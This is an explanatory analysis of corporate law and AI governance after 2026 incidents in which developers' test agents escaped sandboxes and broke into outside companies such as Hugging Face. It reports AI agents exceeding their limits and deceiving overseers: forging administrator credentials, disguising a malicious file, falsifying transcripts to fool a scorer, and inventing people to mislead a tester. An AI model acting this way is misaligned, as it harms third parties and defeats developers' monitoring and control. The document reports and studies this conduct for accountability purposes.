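The facts looked bad for the board. In the 26 months before the company discovered the attack, the full board never discussed cybersecurity. One committee heard a single briefing on it and planned a follow-up that never took place. The company had also used the password "solarwinds123", which an outsider had warned its technology staff about in 2019.

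The Delaware Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the case. The judge agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for online service providers, but two working committees were responsible for it, which was enough for a minimal reporting system. Nobody had told the directors about the password, so they could not have ignored it in bad faith. The judge thought the committees' work looked "far from ideal" but not disloyal. SC Media (2023) reported that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in May 2023 for the lower court's reasons.

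Those two points would help OpenAI's directors, who also had a committee and, as far as anyone outside the company knows, received no warning. The judge's third point, that shareholders had not credibly alleged that SolarWinds itself broke the law, may help them less. Delaware courts had mostly applied the duty in cases where the company did break the law. The judge relied on an earlier ruling about a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, which distinguished between a company that commits an illegal act and one that is the victim of it.

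A developer whose agents enter someone else's systems is closer to being the perpetrator, because its model carried out the intrusion and its staff chose the task and set up the test. The judge in *SolarWinds* also doubted that directors were closely enough connected to a crime committed by outsiders, but that doubt carries less weight when the intrusion came from the company's own test.

The developer may still not have broken the law in the sense an oversight claim requires. Computer intrusion crimes generally require knowledge or intent, and no employee is known to have wanted an agent to attack an outsider. The developer might owe the victim compensation for carelessness even if it committed no crime, but it is uncertain whether that would be enough for an oversight claim.

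Shareholders may have a more promising argument under newer AI safety laws. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and comply with it. If directors knew that staff were not following a framework's legally binding parts, they could be letting the company break the law even if the break-in itself was no crime. The SolarWinds shareholders had no comparable law to rely on, only guidance from the securities regulator and the stock exchange that did not prescribe how to manage cybersecurity.

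### When directors know the company is breaking the law

Delaware directors may not knowingly cause the company to break the law for profit, even if the expected gain is larger than the expected fine. Bubb and Cohen trace this rule to an old principle that a corporation exists only for lawful purposes.

Suppose the board in the earlier puzzle example learns that its agent broke into the hosting firm. The company's lawyers advise that the same test will probably lead to more break-ins and that knowingly repeating it would be illegal. The directors let the test resume unchanged the same day because a product launch is two weeks away. Shareholders would have a strong claim under this rule because the directors understood the legal problem and chose to continue.

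Suppose instead that the directors stop the test, pay for a new sandbox and ask for weekly reports, and a month later an agent escapes through a flaw nobody had found. The second Boeing decision suggests that these directors would win, even though the hosting firm may have suffered the same damage.

OpenAI's September escape is closer to the second version. By then the board's committee had been receiving briefings for two months, so its members could hardly claim not to know that containment could fail. But the company had adopted new rules on pausing, and it stopped training its most powerful models after the escape. A shareholder would need evidence that directors knew the new controls were inadequate and deliberately left them that way.

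### Who could sue, and how they would get the records

An oversight claim of this kind is a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so a victim such as Hugging Face would receive nothing even if the directors lost. The shareholder must generally have owned shares when the conduct took place.

Shareholders can bring oversight claims even if the company is not listed on a stock market. Blue Bell, the company in *Marchand*, was privately held (Foley & Lardner, *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*). In practice, an unlisted company has fewer potential plaintiffs, and its large investors may prefer to press managers in private. Employees can sue if they own shares, but an option to buy shares later does not count as owning them.

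OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. Their shareholders can bring an ordinary oversight claim. But to sue directors for failing to balance the two properly, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The public purpose doesn't give outsiders a right to sue the directors, even if they are the people it is supposed to benefit.

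Alphabet and Meta are listed, so anyone who bought their shares before the relevant events could potentially sue over them. Anthropic priced its initial public offering in November 2026, according to a *Financial Times* headline carried by the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Another headline there put the valuation it was seeking at $1.4 trillion. Without a listing, shareholders would need 2% of the company to bring a claim about its public purpose, which would cost $28 billion at that valuation. A listing lowers the required stake to an amount many investors could afford. People who first bought shares in the offering would still have bought too late to sue over the board's conduct before July.

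OpenAI also has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware holds nonprofit directors to standards developed for ordinary companies (Foley & Lardner, 2024). But a nonprofit has no shareholders to bring a derivative suit, and state attorneys general are mainly responsible for enforcing its directors' duties.

Shareholders usually start by asking for records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets them inspect company documents for a proper purpose. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if they have some credible evidence of it. The plaintiff in *Marchand* used this right to obtain the minutes that never mentioned listeria. Since a 2025 amendment, shareholders can get mainly formal documents, such as minutes and the papers given to directors, and seldom ordinary emails.

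For OpenAI, those documents could show when the committee first heard about the message board or the package store. They would be less likely to show what on-call staff told each other on 27 June. If the minutes from before the attack did not mention containment, shareholders could argue that the board had no working system for reporting on it. But the omission would also undermine any claim that directors had seen a red flag and ignored it.

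### Shareholder suits over AI so far

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported in June that there was still no final decision.

Later suits involving AI companies have raised different issues. In the autumn, Meta's investors sued to block a share restructuring that they say would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares and keep control of the company, according to Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*. The court has set a hearing for January. The suit does not concern the attack by Meta's model on another company. No suit against Alphabet's directors over the Gemini break-ins has drawn as much attention.

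In August a federal judge in New York let part of an investor suit against the pharmacy company CVS go ahead. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* says the claim concerns misleading statements about the effects of CVS's use of AI. Investors in such a case argue that the company misled them, so they do not have to prove that the board failed in its oversight.

No oversight suit is known, but this is weak evidence that none is coming, because shareholders normally request records before suing and companies seldom announce those requests. In the SolarWinds case, shareholders sued almost eleven months after the attack became public.

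### Does the duty cover the right harm?

Some lawyers think the existing duty is adequate for AI. The D&O Diary argued in June that the duty fills a gap, because no statute governs how companies should use AI tools. That argument fits ordinary companies better than frontier developers, which are now subject to some safety statutes. Law professor Pierluigi Matera takes a similar view in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He thinks AI leaves the legal standard unchanged but changes the evidence directors need to show good faith, such as records of regular reviews and clear routes for escalation.

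Matera writes mainly about companies that use AI to monitor other risks, but his argument that signs of a failing monitoring system can themselves be warnings applies directly to AI developers. On that view, the OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring raised a problem that a board should want to know about, even though they had not predicted an attack. The argument helps shareholders only if the complaint reached someone with a duty to act on it.

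The duty can also change how boards behave without anyone winning a lawsuit. Law firms tell boards to set up committees, schedule reports and record their questions in the minutes. A developer's board that still received no regular reports on containment after the summer of 2026 would have trouble justifying that, especially if the developer's own agents had already attacked someone.

Bubb and Cohen think the doctrine has a deeper flaw, which is that it tries both to make managers serve shareholders and to make companies obey laws that protect everyone else. Courts usually require both a violation of law and a risk central to the business, so outsiders get the most protection where the company already has reasons to be careful. A break-in at a small hosting firm might be illegal but cost a large developer so little that its board could treat the risk as minor.

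They also argue that the doctrine can reward directors for not looking for problems. A board that sets up a channel for reporting a minor risk may receive a warning it cannot safely ignore, whereas shareholders may have nothing to put in a complaint if the channel never existed. Similarly, a developer that monitors every test agent will produce more evidence that could embarrass it than one that monitors none. There is no evidence that OpenAI left its misconduct monitor off the July tests for this reason. The *Marchand* decision limits the tactic for risks at the centre of the business, but the incentive remains for risks that a board can plausibly call peripheral.

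Judges disagree about how far directors' duties should cover harm to other people. In December 2025 one Delaware judge dismissed a claim against a director whose sexual harassment of employees had cost his company about $1.6 million, partly because employment law provided a remedy. Weeks later another judge declined to follow that reasoning and let shareholders sue over alleged sexual misconduct at a property company, treating the abuse of employees as an injury to the company. An AI agent's attack on another company could produce the same disagreement, because the victim has its own legal remedies but the attack also harms the developer.

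Bubb and Cohen would replace the current doctrine with two duties. For business risks, directors would have to maintain reasonable information systems, though the company's charter could still shield them from damages for carelessness. For legal compliance, directors could be liable for gross negligence even if the risk was not central to the business, and the charter could not waive that liability.

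Courts have reasons to be wary of stricter rules. In the second Boeing case, the judge warned that treating every report of a problem as a red flag would turn good reporting into evidence of disloyalty. Managers might respond by telling the board less. Bubb and Cohen's compliance duty would partly avoid this problem, because it would also make directors liable for gross negligence in failing to find out about problems. But the duty would apply only where there was a law for the company to comply with. If no statute or regulation required a developer to keep its test agents out of other companies' systems, directors who neglected containment would be neglecting a business risk, and the charter could still excuse them from paying damages.

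## Are the boards of AI companies able and willing to act?

Under Delaware law, a corporation's board directs its affairs, so the directors of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta all have the authority to stop a test or a release. Whether they use it depends partly on who can replace them and on what managers tell them. OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors of its business, a trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and the founders of Alphabet and Meta control the shareholder vote.

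### OpenAI's two boards

Since October 2025, OpenAI has consisted of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose this structure in return for about twenty commitments. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that the Foundation owned about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion.

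A stake of that size would not normally give control. The Foundation has control because it holds a special class of shares with the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors. The Foundation can also remove directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the corporation needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets.

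On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. If the directors had decided whether to restart hacking tests on 7 July, they could not legitimately have approved the restart to avoid the cost of delaying a product launch. But the rule applies to directors, and no public account shows that a director took part in that decision.

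The Foundation's board and the corporation's board consist almost entirely of the same people. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, reported in September that Zico Kolter was the only member of the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the corporation's. To dismiss the corporation's board for neglecting safety, nearly all of the Foundation's directors would have to remove themselves from it.

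The agreements give OpenAI until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who serves only the Foundation. By early September OpenAI had not named one. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Any other member of the committee is also a director of the business it oversees, because the two boards overlap.

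The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

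The California agreement also provides for a contract giving the committee a broader power, "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. This right covers development as well as release, so it could plausibly extend to a hacking test or the decision to restart one. But OpenAI has not published the contract, and Not For Private Gain points out that the company has never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

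The committee also depends on others for information. Kolter may attend all meetings of the corporation's board, and he receives everything managers regularly send its directors, plus any other safety information the directors receive. He therefore gets the same safety information as the directors, but this does not help if managers tell neither him nor them about a problem. The committee can demand reports under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, but it has to know what to ask for. Neither agreement expressly requires managers to tell the committee when a sandbox fails.

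### The limits of the Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group is closer to the work than the board is, but executives can decide without it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designated deputy also appoints the group's chair and decides how much money and staff the work gets.

The group has a fast track for rapidly developing risks of "severe harm", the framework's term for catastrophes. Agents taking over a package store might not have qualified. If executives reject the group's advice, the framework's decision-making rules do not require anyone to tell the board's committee, although the committee can review the decision if it finds out.

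The framework also predates the restructuring. As of September, it still referred to a single OpenAI board and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. An employee looking in it for who could overrule the chief executive would have found an out-of-date answer.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders of Alphabet and Meta

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. A special class of shares lets them elect a growing part of the board, and eventually a majority. The trustees themselves cannot order a test to stop, so they would have to act through the directors they elect.

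This design avoids OpenAI's overlap, because trustees can replace a director without losing a seat of their own. Its weakness is that a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed with a model that reaches a dangerous capability. They must share the decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead. Even with that rule, directors might not have learned that a contractor had left a test environment connected to the internet.

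Alphabet's and Meta's shareholders elect their directors every year, but some shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of Meta's. Zuckerberg is also Meta's chairman and chief executive. If directors overruled him about a model, he could vote them out at the next election. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, does not control the vote, so the board could overrule or dismiss him with the founders' support.

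Founder control can also help safety. A founder with control could stop a profitable project without fear that other investors would vote him out, but no one at the company could force him to stop it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation's board | The trust elects a growing share, and other stockholders elect the rest | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most of the votes | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes |
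| Who can halt a model | Executives, the Safety and Security Committee, or the board | Executives or the board | Executives or the board | Executives, led by Zuckerberg, or the board |
| What directors are entitled to learn | The committee can demand reports, and its chair receives what the corporation's board receives | Under the 2024 policy, decisions to proceed with models that reach set danger levels | What they ask for; no special rule on test incidents is known | What they ask for; no special rule on test incidents is known |

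The last row understates what directors can find out, because any director of a Delaware corporation may inspect its records for a purpose related to their role as a director. But this right helps only directors who already suspect that something is wrong.

### What a board can do after an incident

A board can stop the work until it has an explanation. It can also hire its own investigators, usually a law firm that reports to the outside directors instead of to managers. This matters most if the investigation needs to cover senior managers' decisions. OpenAI employees say that president Greg Brockman helps make most security decisions there, so investigators who reported only to management would have been examining decisions made by their own bosses.

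Directors can change reporting lines, for instance by requiring the head of security to report every sandbox failure directly to a board committee. This takes little effort and does not require blaming anyone. They can also withhold bonuses or dismiss executives, and they can publish what they find so that outsiders can judge whether the response was adequate.

Wells Fargo's independent directors did several of these things in 2017, after employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. They hired a law firm, published its findings and took back $75 million in pay from two former executives. By then the scandal had been public for months, and the bank was already under heavy pressure from regulators and Congress.

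Dismissing the chief executive is the most drastic step a board can take, and it can fail, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate and published a summary of the firm's conclusions, but not a full report.

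The directors in 2023 had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but employees and investors could make the consequences of using it too damaging. A board might be less constrained on a smaller matter, because employees who threaten to resign over the loss of their chief executive may well accept a two-week halt to a hacking test.

### What OpenAI's committee is known to have done

On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a review with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI said on 28 July that it would take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

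The technical report of 26 August states that OpenAI's safety governance processes reviewed both the investigation and the fixes, then describes the two bodies in general terms. OpenAI reports no questions the committee asked, changes it ordered or conclusions it reached, and the committee is not known to have published its own findings.

Management therefore ran the investigation and the committee oversaw it. OpenAI's statements leave open whether the directors questioned witnesses and sent drafts back or just listened to a few presentations.

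The scope of an investigation also matters. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which includes the attack but not the advice on 27 June to let the run continue. The outside researchers studied how the agents behaved, and no outsider is known to have published an examination of why OpenAI's staff and managers made the decisions they did. OpenAI said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. The committee could ask for independent investigators to carry out that review and for the results to be made public.

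OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team that summer and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news story. The team had monitored catastrophic risks. Dissolving it could weaken oversight by leaving no single team responsible, or it could bring safety work closer to the people building models. It is unclear from the summary whether the board approved the change.

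The table separates what is public from what remains unknown.

| Step open to the board | On the public record at OpenAI | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Commission its own investigation | Management investigated with outside advisers, under the committee's oversight | Whether the committee had its own lawyers or investigators |
| Stop work | OpenAI paused some training and testing | Whether the committee requested or approved any pause |
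| Change reporting lines | New escalation rules, and a reported break-up of the Preparedness team | What directors now hear about automatically |
| Withhold pay | No announcement | Whether any bonus was reduced |
| Remove executives | No announced dismissal over the attack | Whether any executive faced private discipline |
| Publish findings | The company's technical report | The committee's own conclusions |

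### Who decided to pause training?

OpenAI slowed its work in August because of the attack and the abilities of its next model, Astra. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its *Preparedness Framework* required.

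On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra tests and training jobs were also on hold until they could be moved to more secure systems, although some had continued under the strictest controls. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, two days after publishing its technical report on the attack.

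About a month later OpenAI paused again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story from 27 September, reports that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal government websites went beyond what users or staff had asked. TechSpot links the pause to the separate escape of an internal model on 20 September. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

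OpenAI did not identify who made either decision in its announcements, and its August post uses "we" throughout. Altman or a deputy is the most likely decision-maker, given who makes final decisions under the framework. But the committee may have insisted on a pause, or threatened to, and left management to announce it.

The committee was also well placed to judge whether the partial pause in August was enough under OpenAI's own framework. The framework requires the company to stop developing a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards for Astra because it had never written the standards. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities, which leaves room to argue that the requirement had not yet taken effect. The committee's view on whether the pause was enough is not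 public.

### Has any executive been held to account?

None of the four companies has announced that an executive lost a job or pay because of the incidents. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the attack, so the attack was not the reason he left. Fortune reported that on 23 July Brockman avoided journalists' questions about the attack, saying that OpenAI was still investigating.

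Anthropic's published accounts of its incidents mostly cover the models, the test environments and the company's security work, and don't describe what the board or the trust did. Even less is public about the boards of Alphabet and Meta, since neither company has published a comparable investigation.

This silence is weak evidence that boards have not acted. Boards often discipline executives privately, and listed companies normally report their top executives' pay in the spring, so a pay cut at Alphabet or Meta for 2026 might not become public until 2027. OpenAI is unlisted and has no equivalent duty to publish its executives' pay each year.

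No record showing that directors failed to act has become public. Such a record might be minutes from July that show no discussion of containment, or testimony that the committee learned of the package store incident and asked nothing about it.

Dismissals alone would also be a poor measure of accountability. If OpenAI's rules did not make clear who should stop a test, punishing the person on call would leave the rules unchanged and make colleagues less willing to report problems. A board could reasonably change the rules first, but it would still have to find out why executives had not set clear rules earlier and whether any had ignored a warning.

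### The case for mission-based boards

Supporters of OpenAI's structure can point to decisions its committee has already influenced. In May 2026 Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

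These delays are the best evidence that the committee is willing to act, although their reasons and length are not public. They also concern models being prepared for release, when a review is already scheduled. Nobody is known to have asked the committee for a decision about the hacking tests in June and July.

The mission rule could make a difference once a decision reaches OpenAI's directors, mainly by limiting their reasons for not acting. Directors of an ordinary company can already stop an unsafe project, and courts will usually respect that decision, but they can also choose to continue because a delay would be expensive. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to give that reason on a safety question.

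The agreements also give the attorneys general of California and Delaware a continuing role. California's attorney general must receive advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and the corporation's senior staff must be available to meet with the office every quarter. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Alphabet and Meta have regulators, but no public official has a comparable role in protecting a founding mission at either company.

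Some critics of OpenAI's restructuring still thought the agreements were worth having. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, but maintained that the restructuring went against the charity's mission.

### The case that commercial pressure weakens them

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and its safety committee has since delayed models. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business, which now seems too strong. But neither example is conclusive, because Altman returned within days and the delays may have done the company little harm.

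The more specific criticism is that the overseers have other interests in the business. Vélez and Vince both run companies that are important enough as OpenAI customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. The corporation must have a majority of independent directors, but its own board judges who is independent. Altman is the only director who is also an employee, so the board easily meets the requirement if "independent" only means "not an employee".

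A coalition of labour, charitable and civic groups made a related complaint in May. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, disclosed in the Musk case, raised serious questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. The coalition asked California's attorney general to revisit the agreement. Its press release does not quote the messages, and even if Microsoft did influence who joined the board, that would not prove it influenced a later safety decision.

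The committee may also lack the people to do its job. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the corporation. The Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive of its own in September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

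Taylor was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have been describing the committee's oversight role. Still, a few part-time directors cannot inspect thousands of tests themselves. Unless they have staff who can read logs and question engineers, they depend on the managers whose decisions they are supposed to check. The California agreement entitles the Foundation to staff and resources from the corporation at no charge, so a lack of money should not prevent it from getting help. But help from the corporation's own employees would be less independent.

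A stock market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner, would put a different kind of pressure on its directors. The Foundation would keep formal control as long as it kept its special shares, and California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice before the Foundation consented to a change in the right to appoint directors. But halting a model could lower the share price the same day, and employees who hold shares would lose money. Directors would then face the employees whose threat to leave led the board to reverse its 2023 decision to remove Sam Altman as CEO.

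A listing would also bring some scrutiny that OpenAI now avoids, including regular disclosure of executives' pay and material risks. It is less certain that a listing would protect the committee, because its approval right rests on an unpublished contract between the Foundation and the corporation. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive a listing. It also asks that the annual mission report, which the agreements require, disclose how the committee learned of the summer's incidents and what it did about them.

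## What must a developer tell the victim, regulators and the public?

A developer whose agents break into another company has few legal duties to tell anyone. No general US rule requires it to contact the victim, California's frontier AI law covers a narrow set of incidents, and the federal securities rules on hacking mainly concern companies that get hacked. Most of what the public knows about the 2026 incidents came out because a company chose to publish it, journalists found it or an investigator demanded it.

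### Telling the victim

Data breach laws put the duty to notify on the company that holds the data. In California, a business that loses certain kinds of personal information must tell the people affected within 30 days, a deadline that took effect in January 2026. If OpenAI's agents had taken such information from Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to notify its users. The statute does not require an intruder to come forward.

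OpenAI did come forward, though it has published a date for only one of the parties its agents affected.

| Affected party | How it found out | When OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Detected the intrusion itself, then learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible | 20 July |
| Organization 1 and the user whose account the agents used | OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove the agents' files, which probably involved contacting the service | No date published |
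| Modal and its customer | Modal has confirmed that its own platform was intact; who told the customer is unknown | No date published |
| Holders of two other accounts | OpenAI said on 28 July that it was notifying the owners of affected services | No date published |
| DseWiki, the German wiki | Unknown | Unknown |

In early September, OpenAI was still notifying parties its models had affected "in less significant ways", according to its statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Some may have waited seven weeks or more. On 28 July, OpenAI had also promised to notify service owners, meaning the companies that run the services. A customer whose exposed password an agent used may hear nothing unless the company passes the message on.

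A developer should contact the victim before it fully understands what happened. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders called Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and learned only from the exchange that followed that OpenAI's own agents were the intruders. Waiting to finish the investigation would have delayed both the warning and that discovery.

A useful first notice can be short. The small hosting firm in the earlier puzzle example would need to know which machine the agent entered and when, which passwords it took, where it put the copied file, and whether anything it started is still running. The firm would also need a phone number for someone who can answer questions at night, but it could wait a month for an explanation of why the agent did it.

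### Hugging Face's request for the logs

Hugging Face wanted more than a notice. After meeting OpenAI executives, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, posted two requests on 25 July, ITPro reported. He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that researchers everywhere could study them. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build defences. Two days later, OpenAI had not publicly committed to either, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

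Others made similar requests. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted former OpenAI director Helen Toner asking for "far more details" and reported that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research posted 13 points he thought OpenAI should explore. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report after completing its review.

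OpenAI had reasons to refuse a full public release of the traces. The Next Web noted that they would show competitors in detail how OpenAI's models behave without their usual restraints. The traces would also contain working attacks and other people's passwords. OpenAI instead gave METR and Redwood private access to transcripts, and Greenblatt became one of the investigators.

That arrangement was better suited to answering the researchers' questions than the victim's. Hugging Face had recovered records of thousands of the agents' actions from its own servers, but it could not tell from them where copies of its data went afterwards. OpenAI could have given Hugging Face the relevant parts of the logs in confidence. It may have done so, since it says it contributed to Hugging Face's account of the attack. A victim has a much stronger claim to see what an agent did on its systems than the public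 has to see everything.

### Was the July attack a critical safety incident in California?

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

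The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train the research model behind most of the attack, but it describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the law very likely applies. The law also covers models meant for internal use, since each report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

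The definition has four parts, and an incident needs to meet only one.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the July attack fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury | No. The agents are not known to have taken any weights, and nobody suffered physical harm |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Almost certainly not, because the damage was too small |
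| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but without physical harm |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes |

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. In July the agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. This conduct closely matches the definition, but as far as anyone knows, the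 damage was far below the threshold.

The rule on deception requires no injury or financial loss. In July the agents forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's package store accepted as real, and one stored a malicious file under the name of a trusted one. The statute does not say that a person must be deceived, though a company lawyer could object that these tricks fooled only software. METR and Redwood also found agents falsifying passages in their transcripts to fool the scorer. Developers use scorers to check what their models have done, so misleading one comes close to subverting monitoring.

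The exception for tests is narrow. OpenAI designed its test to measure whether agents could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, and it built a sandbox specifically to stop them from leaving. OpenAI might still argue that an escape is the kind of behaviour such a test elicits, because it had asked the models to hack assigned targets using complex methods.

The hardest question is whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had a narrow goal and did limited damage. But hundreds of them organised themselves, found unknown flaws and took over parts of a working company's infrastructure in less than a day. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first announcement, so it would have trouble arguing later that the attack revealed little about the danger.

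The attack was probably reportable, though a court might disagree. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI first linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, the report would have been due by 4 August. But deception of the developer is also reportable, even when it harms no outsider, so the period could have begun on 5 July, when responders found that agents had made themselves administrators of the package store. In that case, the report would have been due by 20 July.

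It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report. SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Any serious assessment after July would have to discuss the attack.

SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer, but it covers harm to third parties only if the harm is physical or catastrophic. Anthropic's models got out through a connection that people had left open, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done, so they did not deceive their developer. Anthropic therefore probably had nothing to report, even though one of the models deleted a stranger's records. Lying to outsiders doesn't count either, as when Mythos 5 invented several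 people to mislead a programmer in the UK government's test.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any of these incidents. Amendments in 2026 brought its definitions largely into line with California's, and the July attack would raise the same argument about deception under the New York law.

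The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have fitted the attack better. It covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", as well as critical failures of technical or administrative controls. Either counted only if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so whether the attack qualified would still have been open to dispute. But the state would not have had to show that the agents deceived anyone.

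In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these by their results:

- **Death or serious harm to health.** The July attack caused neither.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Hugging Face rebuilt its servers, and a site for sharing AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure.
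- **A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.** This might apply if the agents had taken Europeans' personal data, but the known customer material was five datasets and operational data about searches.
- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, which could qualify if a regulator treats computer systems and data as property.

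OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance with the Act. The Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that this deadline is five days from when the provider becomes aware, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 20 July, so an initial report would have been due by 25 July.

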